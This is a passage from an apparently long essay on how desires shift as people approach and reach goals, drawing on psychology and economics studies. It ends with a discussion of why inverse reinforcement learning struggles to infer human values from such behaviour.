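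- The tendency to avoid something frightening also gets stronger as it gets nearer.
- Avoidance rises more steeply than approach.
- A stronger drive, such as more hunger or more fear, raises the whole of its gradient.

Suppose a person is d steps from a goal, their tendency to approach it is 10 − d, and their tendency to avoid it is 14 − 3d. Both tendencies grow as the person gets closer, but avoidance grows three times as fast. At four steps, approach is 6 and avoidance is 2, so the person advances. At two steps, both are 8. At one step, approach is 9 and avoidance is 11, so the person backs away. Someone more than two steps away moves closer and someone nearer retreats, so both end up hovering around two steps from the goal.

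The same arithmetic shows why encouragement can be an unpleasant way to help. Raising approach by 2 at every distance moves the crossing point to one step, and so does lowering avoidance by 2. But at that point both tendencies are 11 if approach was raised and only 9 if avoidance was lowered. The person gets equally close, but feels more torn after being encouraged than after being reassured.

The model predicts a change of course only because of its third assumption, that avoidance rises more steeply than approach. If avoidance were 8 − d, it would rise at the same rate as approach, and the person would walk straight to the goal. Miller explained the difference in steepness by arguing that hunger comes from inside the animal and stays with it everywhere, while learned fear depends on reminders, which are most plentiful close to the danger. Brown's 1948 experiment also measured how hard rats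 pulled away from a place where they had received shocks, and this pull had a steeper gradient than their pull towards food. But when Rigby trained rats to expect food after a light and a shock after a buzzer, their activity rose over the ten seconds before each, with no evidence that one rise was steeper. Whether the gradients cross therefore needs to be checked in each case.

Unlike a rat in an alley, a person approaching a wedding can't stop partway, because time keeps moving. If Miller's model applies to goals with a date, people should waver as the date approaches and look for ways to postpone it. Postponing the event would make it distant again, so they should regain their enthusiasm, agree to a new date, and become frightened again as it approaches. This prediction is inferred from Miller's model, and he did not test it.

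### Parachutists, students and runners

Fenz asked first-time parachute jumpers, shortly after landing, to rate how much they had looked forward to the jump (approach) and how much they had wanted to call it off (avoidance) at 14 moments, from the week before to just after landing. A week ahead, approach was far higher than avoidance. By the time they boarded the aircraft, avoidance was higher, and it peaked at the signal to get ready. Avoidance fell once they were standing outside on the step, and approach was higher again during the free fall.

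These ratings support the idea that fear can overtake desire near the end, but less strongly than they seem to. The jumpers gave a 10 to the moment they had been keenest and a 1 to the moment they had been least keen, and rated avoidance the same way. Someone whose worst fear was mild would still have given it a 10, so the exact point where the two lines cross means little. The jumpers also gave all the ratings from memory, after everything had gone well. And approach fell steeply as the jump came closer, whereas Miller assumed it would rise.

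Physical measurements made before the jump do not have these weaknesses. Fenz read out words that varied in how closely they related to parachuting and recorded the electrical response of people's skin, which increases with arousal. Novices responded more strongly to more relevant words, and for every one of them this increase was steeper on the day of a jump than two weeks before. They also recalled fewer neutral words and responses as the jump approached, from an average of 8.2 two weeks before to 5.7 the day before and 3.9 on the day. People who were not jumping showed no such decline.

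The jumpers said they wanted to turn back when they boarded the plane, but they still jumped. Fenz attributed this to commitment and fear of losing face. The reluctance showed later, when nobody was watching. At one large parachuting centre, fewer than 15 percent of 2,800 first-time jumpers ever made a second jump. One of Fenz's participants saw other people's parachutes malfunction and reacted very strongly to the words the day before his next jump. He said he would go ahead, but he never came back to the airfield.

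Experience seems to move the fear earlier. In a 1965 study, Epstein and Fenz compared novice parachutists with experienced ones, whose avoidance peaked well before the jump and had fallen by the time they left the aircraft. People are therefore more likely to retreat late the first time they pursue a frightening goal.

Hyperbolic discounting could also explain why people back out. If a jump brings 50 units of terror on the day and 100 units of pride three days later, the figures are the same as in the table above. The pride outweighs the terror ten days ahead but not on the day, so no separate fear gradient is necessary. But discounting cannot explain why avoidance dropped on the step outside the aircraft, when the jump was closer than ever. Fenz noted that the worst moment was when the person had to commit, and that the fear eased once the jump was inevitable.

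More ordinary goals can follow a similar pattern. In *When goals loom darker*, Brandstätter, Koletzko and Bettschart (2019) ran three studies of people who were pursuing a degree or preparing for a half-marathon. They measured nearness by such things as the time left and how close people felt, and in one case manipulated it. In all three studies, the effect of nearness depended on how mixed people's feelings about the goal were. For people with very mixed feelings, being closer went with weaker commitment or weaker intentions.

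Three studies with different goals and measures are better evidence than one, though all three come from the same research group. They also measured what people intended to do, which can be far from what they actually do, as the parachutists show. For example, an ambivalent student a month from graduating may well feel less committed than a year earlier and still graduate.

### From the best option to the practical one

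People may also judge near and distant goals by different standards. In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed that people think mainly about how desirable an event is when it is distant, and about how feasible it is when it is near. In one of their experiments, students chose between course assignments that differed in how interesting and how difficult they were. Interest mattered more to the students when the assignment was in the distant future, and difficulty mattered more when they would have to do it soon.

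This can reverse a choice. Suppose the house scores 9 for desirability and 4 for feasibility, and the flat scores 6 and 8. Years ahead, the woman gives desirability 80 percent of the weight and feasibility the rest, so the house gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 and the flat gets 6.4. Three weeks before signing, she gives desirability 40 percent, so the house gets 6 and the flat gets 7.2. She switches once the weight on desirability falls below four sevenths, or about 57 percent, even though both homes are as desirable and feasible as before.

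People can start to think more about feasibility as a goal gets closer even if they are neither impatient nor afraid. This shift can also look the same as learning. As the date of a home purchase approaches, buyers find out more about builders, mortgages and bus routes, and it makes sense to think about them when there is a decision to make. An experiment can vary the date while holding the information constant, but outside a laboratory the two usually change together. The size of the shift is also uncertain for purchases as expensive as a home, because buyers have strong reasons to think about feasibility years in advance.

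### When progress makes room for something else

Success can also lead people away from a goal. In four studies, Fishbach and Dhar's *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005) found that people who felt they had made progress towards a goal were more willing to choose things that conflicted with it. A dieter who feels well on the way to a target weight may treat this as permission to eat cake. The effect depends on how much progress people perceive, which also seemed to matter to the café customers with bonus stamps, although in their case it made them hurry towards the goal.

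Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007) offered a way to reconcile such findings, based on a diary study and two experiments. In their account, the effect of progress depends on how people feel about it and how much is left to do. Feeling good about progress encourages people to try harder when the goal is far away, but leads them to coast and put their effort into something else when it is close. Feeling bad about progress does the opposite, so people who are worried near the end work harder, and people who are discouraged at the start are more likely to give up.

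Some of this switching is sensible. Suppose another evening of revision would raise a student's chance of passing chemistry from 97 to 98 percent, or the chance of passing history from 60 to 65 percent. If both exams matter equally, the evening is five times as useful for history. The student should spend it on history, even though passing chemistry matters as much as before. The dieter who uses progress to justify eating cake is different, because the cake undoes some of that progress.

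Whether a partly completed goal is worth anything probably matters as well. A card with nine of its ten stamps doesn't earn a free coffee. Players in Holton and colleagues' game likewise got nothing for a nearly full fishing net, so they would have lost a great deal by easing off near the end. Someone who has lost most of the weight they wanted to lose, however, already has most of the benefit. Progress may make people feel free to switch mainly when a partly completed goal is worth having or when success seems safe, which would fit both sets of results. The studies by Fishbach and Dhar and by Louro and colleagues are better evidence that people briefly indulge or reduce their effort than that they give up a goal permanently.

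### Forecasting a particular case

People will most likely speed up as they near a goal if they want it without reservations, have no quicker reward available and are not yet sure of success. People are more likely to change course under the following conditions.

| Explanation | When to expect it | Likely change | What should bring the old plan back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | A rival option is about to become available and pays off sooner | Towards the smaller, quicker reward | Moving both options equally far into the future |
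| Fear | The goal itself is both attractive and frightening, especially the first time | Away from the goal, with wavering and requests for delay | Postponement, until the new date gets close |
| Practical difficulties | The most desirable option is also the hardest to carry out | Towards the easier option | Help with the difficulties, or a later date |
| Felt progress | Success seems safe and something else needs attention | Less effort, or a switch to another goal | News that success is less certain |

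If the woman had changed course out of fear, we would expect her to buy nothing for now and ask the seller of the house for more time. If she had done so because she felt she had made progress, we would expect her to stop checking the paperwork and spend some of her savings on a holiday. She bought the flat instead, which fits both temptation and practical difficulties, because the flat was quicker to enjoy and easier to manage.

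To tell those two explanations apart, one would have to offer her a home that is quick but difficult to get and another that is slow but easy. Suppose she could move into the first next week but would struggle to get a loan, while the second came with a loan already arranged but would not be empty for a year. Temptation would favour the first, and a concern with feasibility would favour the second. Making both homes a year away would not distinguish the explanations, because both predict that she would then go back to the house.

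Several of these causes can act on the same person at once. A runner a week before a first half-marathon may dread the race, prefer a warm bed to a last training run, and also feel well prepared. All three reduce training, but they lead to different predictions about whether the runner will race. A runner who prefers a warm bed will probably miss one session but still race, and one who feels well prepared has little reason to stay away. Dread is the best reason to expect the runner to miss the race, though judging by the parachutists, a runner whose friends have come to watch will probably turn up.

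## What happens to a desire after it is satisfied?

A month after moving into her flat, the woman no longer looks at property listings because she has the home she needed. If the building burned down, she would start looking again the same day. Two years later, she might look again because a flat without a balcony no longer seems good enough. Her aspiration level, the result she currently regards as good enough, would then have risen, and losing the flat might not lower it again.

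Satisfying a desire can suppress it for a while or replace it with a larger one. Our knowledge of the short-term effects comes mostly from laboratory experiments and models of bodily needs. The long-term effects are harder to measure, and researchers disagree about some of them even when they use the same data.

### Eating until full

Many bodily needs have a setpoint, a level of something, such as food or warmth, that a person tries to reach and not exceed. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of motivation on this idea. They define an animal's drive, D, as the distance between its bodily state and its setpoint. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces that distance:

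reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the setpoint for food is 10 units, a hungry person has had none, and drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. Drive starts at 10² = 100. The first unit of food lowers it to 81, for a reward of 19. The tenth lowers it from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. The eleventh overshoots the setpoint and raises drive back to 1, for a reward of −1. The first three units provide just over half of the total reward.

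A person like this can reverse a choice without any change in their utility function. Suppose they are 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, and their total drive is the sum of the squares of these shortfalls. A unit of water reduces drive by 16 − 9 = 7 and a unit of food by 9 − 4 = 5, so they choose water. After two units of water, another would reduce drive by only 3, while a unit of food would still reduce it by 5, so they choose food. Their preference is state-dependent, and they will choose water again once they are thirsty enough.

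Keramati and Gutkin's full formula raises each shortfall to a power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root of the total. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, an unmet need also makes other rewards less attractive. With n = 4 and m = 2, a unit of food is worth 5 to someone who is 3 units short of food and not thirsty, but only 2.9 to someone who is also 3 units short of water. Similarly, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

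The theory also explains why impatience is useful. Without discounting, a person who goes from 0 to 10 units collects a total reward of 100 whether they eat today or nearly starve for a month first, because the extra reward from eating later cancels out the punishment for going hungry. Only someone who discounts the future has a reason to eat soon. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoint.

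### Why needs and targets pull in opposite directions

The value of further progress can rise or fall as a person nears the setpoint, depending on how the penalty grows with distance from it. The figures below use three penalties, all with a setpoint of 10.

| Penalty for distance | 1st unit | 5th unit | 10th unit | 11th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance | 19 | 11 | 1 | −1 |
| The distance itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
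| Square root of the distance | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1 | −1 |

The square root describes a goal that acts as a reference point, where the last step matters most. Hunger follows the opposite pattern, since a starving person will do a great deal for the first mouthful and very little for the last.

Keramati and Gutkin require n to exceed m, which rules out the square-root pattern for bodily needs. Extending the theory to targets requires a different curve, and if that curve can be chosen freely, the theory no longer predicts whether effort rises or falls near the goal. The penalty for overshooting is also hard to apply to targets. Too much food is unpleasant, but few runners mind finishing a minute faster than planned.

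In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form "cognitive setpoints" for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and find progress towards them rewarding. For example, a school student who decides to become a lawyer picks that goal without comparing every possible future. She then does whatever brings it closer, such as studying for her exams instead of going out with friends.

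Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. On each turn, participants chose between offers of the two animals, and they gave about as much weight to which animal their zoo was short of as to the size of the offers. But the experimenters paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so they earned more by keeping the numbers even.

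They also cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. That would be a setpoint for income. But the economist Henry Farber later examined the city's taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, which is what we would expect from people without a daily target.

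Juechems and Summerfield accept that distance to a setpoint can't explain everything people do. People take another bite of dessert when they are full, and animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. The researchers also admit that they don't know how people acquire their goals. The theory can therefore describe what happens to a student's wish to become a lawyer once the student has qualified, but not which wish comes next.

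### Satiation is not forgetting

When an animal stops working for a reward, it may have had enough, or it may have learned that the work no longer produces the reward. One experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalysed produced both effects at once. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and set up a new yellow key to deliver water, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other.

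Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key because it no longer worked. The animals that drank by mouth learned to peck the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as they filled up. The animals that received water in the stomach never learned to peck it, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well. In other tests, how soon animals stopped depended only on the total amount of water, not on how it reached the stomach.

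Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals learn what to want from taste and other sensations in the mouth, but stop wanting it when the body has enough. A bird may peck a yellow key less because it has drunk enough, while another pecks a green key less because it has learned that the key no longer gives water. The slowdown looks the same in both birds, but the difference appears when they are thirsty again. The first goes straight back to the yellow key, while the second has no reason to return to the green one.

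The value learned for something can also persist for a while after the need is met. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later used the same definition of reward to simulate eating over long periods, and *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* used it to study appetite in depression. In the depression study, a simulated healthy eater that started out fasting learned to value eating highly and continued to do so for some time after passing its setpoint. It cut back only after it had been punished repeatedly for the excess. This might be one reason people overeat after a fast, though the result comes from a simulation.

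A single setpoint for food also leaves out variety. *Savoring Satiety* describes sensory-specific satiety, in which a food someone has just eaten becomes less pleasant than foods they haven't eaten, however full they are. After a large plate of pasta, a person may refuse more pasta and then enjoy ice cream. Someone who saw only the refusal would conclude that the person was full.

### Losing interest after success

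Goals unrelated to the body can lose their pull in a similar way. In 2004, the psychologists Melissa Ferguson and John Bargh reported that people's immediate reactions to things useful for a goal were more positive while they were pursuing it than after they had achieved it. These reactions can differ from what people choose on reflection. For example, a student who has passed the final exam may react less positively to the textbook but still decide to keep it.

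After earning a free coffee, the café customers in Kivetz and colleagues' study slowed almost to their original pace. People slow down less in other loyalty programmes. In *Recurring Goals and Learning*, Nunes and Drèze (2010) found that people bought less often after earning a reward, but still more often than when they first joined. They also found that airline passengers who had earned a higher status flew more at the start of the next year and were more likely to earn it again.

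Nunes and Drèze think that success teaches people that they are able to reach the reward. Airline records can't establish this, because a passenger who earns status may simply have a job that involves a lot of travel. Better evidence comes from a laboratory game in which participants judged from facial expressions whether the experimenter was lying, either in one set of 30 trials or in three sets of 10. Reaching a set goal raised their confidence in their ability, even after the researchers controlled for overall performance.

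Success can also come too easily to teach people anything. In a scenario study, Nunes and Drèze found that people expected to try harder when a programme gave a reward for every $500 instead of every $1,000, but rewards for every $100 discouraged them. If this explanation is right, part of what remains after a reward is learning rather than a stronger desire. A person who has filled one coffee card doesn't want the coffee more than before, but can better judge whether the effort will succeed.

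Some goals take continued effort after they are reached. A person who has reached a target weight, for example, then has to stay there. At the same conference, Stamatogiannakis, Chattopadhyay and Chakravarti reported five studies of these maintenance goals. People judged it harder to keep up their current level of exercise than to increase it by five minutes a day, although the increase is more work. They could think of more reasons why they might fail at maintaining something than at increasing it, and fewer reasons why they might succeed. This may help explain why someone who has just reached a goal starts looking for a slightly higher one.

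### Wanting something and liking it

Wanting is the pull towards something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that they involve partly separate brain processes. As Juechems and Summerfield describe his theory, an animal may like sugar because it tastes good, while how much it wants sugar also depends on how hungry it is. People usually like what they wanted once they have it.

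In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), Litt, Khan and Shiv showed that frustration can make people want something more but like it less. In their first experiment, people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. In the second, people who missed out on a reward they had expected were more likely to choose a similar item, but rated it lower.

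The people in these experiments had been denied something, so the results do not show that ordinary success makes people like things less. The effect was also strongest among people who do not feel emotions intensely. But the finding means that someone who pays a high price for something will not always be glad to have it. If the seller had rejected the woman's first offer on the flat, she might have raised her bid partly because of the rejection, then felt little for the flat after moving in.

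### When "enough" moves up

Some desires return at a higher level. Since 1971, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag and his colleagues have measured this by asking people what household income they would call very bad, sufficient, good and so on, given their circumstances. People with higher incomes give higher answers. Van Praag (1988), in *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept*, calls this "preference drift". By the usual estimate, these answers rise by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent of extra income, although the figure varies between samples.

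Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, later analysed the answers of 3,962 West German workers from 1997. The income they called "just sufficient" rose by 0.54 percent for each 1 percent increase in actual income. The figure was 0.47 for a "very low" income and 0.57 for a "very good" one. So 0.6 is a reasonable approximation for "sufficient" income, but slightly high for this sample.

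Suppose someone earns 2,000 a month and regards 1,500 as sufficient, so their income is 1.3 times what they need by their own standard. If their pay doubles to 4,000, they expect to have 2.7 times enough. But with a drift of 0.54, the amount they regard as sufficient rises to about 2,180, and 4,000 is then only 1.8 times enough. They are better off by their own standard than before, but by less than they expected. If drift were complete, their standard would double along with their pay, and they would end up back at 1.3.

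In the German answers, family size had almost three times as much effect on what people called a very low income as on what they called a very good one. Van Praag treats the effect of family size as a sign of real needs, and the effect of a person's own income as psychological. On that reading, the answers suggest that people judge poverty mainly by what a household has to buy, and comfort more by what they are used to.

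The main weakness of these estimates is that they compare different people instead of following the same people through a pay rise. High earners may have higher standards because they live in expensive cities, or they may have become high earners because they were never easily satisfied. Either would produce a relationship between income and standards even if pay rises never changed anyone's standards.

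Van Praag reports estimates in which people judge their income against a weighted average of their past, present and expected future incomes. Past income gets 72 percent of the weight at age 20, almost none at 40, and 46 percent at 70. Present income gets 81 percent at 40. If these weights are right, a 40-year-old's standards should adjust quickly to a pay rise, and a 20-year-old's more slowly.

*The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) found that people's income aspirations rise with their own income and with the average income in their community. At a given income, people with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. A person could therefore become harder to satisfy without earning any more, for example by moving to a richer town.

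Drift in aspiration levels can affect which options people look for, although it does not change how they rank incomes. Someone whose idea of a sufficient income has risen from 1,500 to 2,180 still prefers 4,000 to 2,000. But if they earn 2,000, they may now take a second job, whereas before they might have turned down overtime. Whether aspirations level off depends on how closely they follow results and on how results respond to the extra effort.

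### Does the satisfaction last?

Rising standards are one reason to expect hedonic adaptation, in which people's happiness drifts back towards its old level after their lives get better or worse. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described this as a "hedonic treadmill" in 1971. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study that compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a control group. The winners were not clearly happier than the control group. The paralysed people were less happy, but still rated themselves above the middle of the happiness scale.

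That study was small, and the researchers interviewed people only after the event, so we don't know how happy they had been before. Larger studies that follow the same people over time have had mixed results. Medium-sized lottery prizes in Britain improved winners' mental wellbeing, and the improvement was still there two years later. Severe disability often lowers life satisfaction permanently. In a survey of 3,608 Germans over 17 years, most people's satisfaction stayed within a fairly narrow range, but about a quarter moved to a different level.

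The findings on income conflict directly. *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* found in German data that people adapted to a change in income within four years, but it found no adaptation to a change in status. In the first year, a one-standard-deviation rise in status increased happiness by the same amount as a rise in income of about half a standard deviation. Over five years, it was equivalent to a rise in income of 2.85 standard deviations, because the effect of income faded. People on the political left adapted to income but not to status, and people on the right did the reverse.

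Wealth may matter too. In the German survey, homeowners had fully adapted to higher incomes after about seven years, while renters, who are probably poorer, had not. This would fit the idea that extra money has a lasting effect as long as it still pays for things a household needs.

*People do not adapt*, however, found no adaptation to income at all in German data from 1984 to 2015 and British data from 1996 to 2017. It estimated the effects of past and present income together and controlled for earlier changes in many other circumstances. People also did not get used to the incomes of those they compared themselves with, and the effect of these comparisons may even have grown over time. Since German data support opposite conclusions depending on the method, it would be unwise to assume that the pleasure of a higher income wears off completely. Van Praag also looked for the complete drift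 that Brickman and Campbell had in mind and did not find it.

People who have adapted completely to a gain may still care about keeping it. Someone who moved to a quiet street five years ago may be no happier than before and still refuse to go back to a noisy one. Happiness scores measure how people feel about their lives, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences. The scores may also shift because people use the scale differently, as when someone who has met happier people rates the same life a 7 instead of an 8.

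### Values in richer societies

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that prosperity changes what whole societies want. In surveys from 1970 onwards, he asked people to choose their two most important aims for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting freedom of speech. He called people who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. In Western Europe, materialists greatly outnumbered postmaterialists among old people, but not among those who had grown up after the Second World War.

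Inglehart argued that people value most what is in short supply, so security matters less to those who have plenty of it. He also argued that people form their basic values when they are young and largely keep them. Prosperity therefore changes a society's values mainly as secure generations replace insecure ones, and much less by changing the minds of people who become rich at 50. This resembles a setpoint model in that a need fades once it is met, but here the effect appears over decades and mostly as a difference between generations.

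Critics doubted that the questions measured values. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list included rising prices but not unemployment. In the early 1980s, inflation fell and unemployment rose in much of Europe. People worried about jobs had no reason to choose prices, and some chose free speech or more say in government instead. The survey counted them as more postmaterialist, although they were as anxious about the economy as before. When Clarke and colleagues later ran an experiment that replaced the item about prices with one about jobs, the results changed considerably.

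Another critic, Scott Flanagan, argued that the list mixed up how much people care about money with how much they care about freedom compared with order. The differences between generations persisted as those generations aged, which supports Inglehart's view that they are not just a phase of youth. But the criticisms make it risky to read year-to-year movements in the index as changes in values. The theory predicts rather little about someone who has just reached a goal, because Inglehart expected adults' values to be fairly stable.

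### Do people see it coming?

Someone who knew that a desire would fade or grow could plan for it. People do seem to know the direction of many such changes, but they underestimate the size. Economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias in 2003. In their model, a person predicts a value somewhere between the true future value and the value the same thing has now:

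predicted value = (1 − a) × value in the future state + a × value in the present state

where a is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes that nothing will change. Take the eater with a setpoint of 10, for whom a unit of food is worth 19 when empty and 1 when nearly full. With a = 0.5, an empty shopper who is buying for a time when they will be nearly full predicts a value of 10. If the unit costs the equivalent of 5, they buy it and later regret it. The hungry office workers in Read and van Leeuwen's study, who ordered fewer healthy snacks for the following week, may have made this kind of mistake.

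Catalogue orders show the same thing outside the laboratory. In 2007, Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang reported that people who ordered winter clothing on colder days were more likely to return it. The weather on the day of the order is a poor guide to how useful a coat will be over several winters, so the customers probably gave too much weight to how cold they felt at the time.

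People also misjudge how they will feel after important successes and failures. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, which gives an academic a permanent post. The professors expected to be much happier if they got it. But former assistant professors at the same university were about equally happy whether or not they had got tenure. As with van Praag's incomes, the comparison was between different people.

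Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of this error comes from the wording of the questions. People asked how happy they will be in general after an event may instead answer how happy they will be about the event. An assistant professor who expects to be delighted about tenure might still know that it will be a small part of life three years later. Levine and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate when this misunderstanding was less likely.

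People may also mispredict their tastes and values over longer periods. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion", in which people believe that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in the future. Their six studies had more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. In one, 7,519 people recruited through a television show's website filled in a personality questionnaire. They then filled it in again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. At every age, people who looked forward predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

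The researchers found the same gap for basic values and for preferences such as favourite food, music and best friend. They studied preferences partly because people should remember an old favourite band better than an old personality. They also compared their personality results with changes that another study had recorded as they happened, and concluded that wrong predictions explained at least part of the gap.

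Critics replied that the studies compared different age groups rather than following the same people for ten years. A 30-year-old may remember more change than a 20-year-old will go through, either because memory exaggerates or because the two grew up at different times. A mathematical objection is harder to answer. Suppose each person's score for sociability is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. The best single guess is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no change, even though everyone's score will change by one point.

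The objection also applies to some yes-or-no questions. If each person has a 40 percent chance of having a new favourite food in ten years, "no" is the best answer when they are asked whether it will change. But if everyone answers no, 40 percent will be wrong. To show an illusion, researchers would need to ask people how likely a change is, or how large it will be in either direction, and compare the answers with what later happens.

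One of the six studies avoids part of this problem by using prices. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 170 people what they would pay for concert tickets. On average, one group said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while another said they would pay $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago within the next week. The best-guess argument does not explain this gap, because a person who thought there was an even chance of losing interest in a band should offer less for a distant concert. But nobody had to buy a ticket, and a band that was popular ten years ago may have got worse.

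## Can a system learn values from behaviour that depends on distance to the goal?

An AI assistant that followed the woman's search for a home would have seen her save for a house for eight years and then buy a flat. To help her with the next decision, it would need to work out what she values. The main method for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that gets a high total score. In IRL, the system observes behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it.

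The estimate depends on a rule that links rewards to behaviour. Most researchers use the exponential rule that also underlies RLHF. In its general form, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × u), where u is the action's expected utility and α measures how decisive the person is. Someone with an α of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high α almost always picks the best option.

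### One goal, two estimates

Suppose a student chooses each evening between working on a thesis and taking time off. Months before the deadline, the student works on 60 percent of evenings. In the last few weeks, this rises to 90 percent. If α is 1, the exponential rule gives the difference in value between the two options as

difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of evenings spent working. The early evenings give ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and the late ones give ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. A system that ignores the deadline therefore infers a value 5.4 times larger from the later data. If it pools equal numbers of early and late evenings, it sees 75 percent and infers 1.10, which is wrong for both periods.

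The error grows quickly as behaviour becomes more consistent. If the student worked on 99 percent of the late evenings, the difference would be 4.60, more than eleven times the early figure. On the music website that Kivetz and colleagues studied, members who were one song short of a certificate almost never stopped rating. A system trained on data from those moments might infer that people place a very high value on rating one more song.

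Recording the distance can remove the error. Suppose the advantage of working comes entirely from a reward at the deadline, the student discounts by 10 percent per week, and the two periods are 16 weeks apart. Since 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.185, an advantage of 2.20 in the later period corresponds to 2.20 × 0.185 ≈ 0.41 in the earlier one, so a single reward explains the student's choices in both periods.

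But the student may have become more decisive instead. The choices depend only on α multiplied by the difference in value, so an α 5.4 times higher near the deadline fits them just as well, without any discounting. A system that knows the distance can predict how the student will spend each evening under either explanation, but it still can't tell whether the thesis matters more to the student in the last weeks.

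### The walker and the doughnut shop

One remedy is to build a known human bias into the rule. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for hyperbolic discounting. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

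Their main example is a walker looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 20, a doughnut is worth 10, and the walker divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps away. At the start, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six, so the discounted values are 10 / 5 = 2 for the doughnut and 20 / 7 = 2.9 for the café. The walker sets off for the café, but the shortest path passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 20 / 3 = 6.7, so the walker goes into the doughnut shop.

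This walker is "naive", because they did not expect to change their mind. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes knows that they would end up with a doughnut if they took the short path. If a detour of eight steps avoids the shop, the café is worth 20 / 9 = 2.2 by that route. This is more than 2, so the sophisticated walker takes the detour.

In the researchers' version, the doughnut chain had a second branch closer to the starting point. A consistent person would have gone either to that branch or all the way to the café, so a standard IRL system has to treat the naive walker's path as a mistake.

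Evans and colleagues' program models many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, decisiveness and impatience, and gives more weight to those more likely to take the observed path. From the naive path, it inferred that the walker was either very erratic or naive. A naive walker must have valued the café more than the doughnut, or they would not have set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

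The program can also reach the opposite conclusion from a simple count. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two of three outings. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this walker preferred the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is only slightly above even odds, but it rose when the researchers had the program start by assuming that erratic behaviour was less likely.

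The same path can also have different explanations. A walker who takes the detour may be avoiding temptation, or may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop on that route is closed. To test whether the program's explanations were plausible, the researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations for the walks, after showing them earlier outings on which the walker had gone to the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

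This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble a human onlooker's, but because the walkers were fictional, it doesn't show that either would be right about a real person. The tests of preference reversals showed that hyperbolic formulas often fail to predict when real people will switch, so a system that relied on them could mistake an ordinary change of mind for temptation.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when people discount non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically, IRL generally can't learn enough about their rewards to identify the behaviour that would be best for them.

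### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

Observing a person in more situations solves some problems in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If a person always takes the bus, for example, the system can learn more by watching what they do when the buses are on strike. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that no amount of observation can separate a person's values from their biases unless the system makes assumptions about one or the other.

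They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The system sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. Someone who buys a flat may want a flat and be good at getting what they want, or they may want a house and give in easily to temptation.

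Researchers often deal with this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never plans ahead.
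- The person hates everything they do, and reliably chooses what they hate most.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation, with lasting goals and particular biases, takes longer to describe. Even if the system found the sensible explanation, a version with every value and bias reversed would be about equally simple. The argument depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design a language that makes the sensible explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their claims about simplicity semi-formal.

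A wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. If a system knows nothing about how people plan, whatever it does, some possible reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

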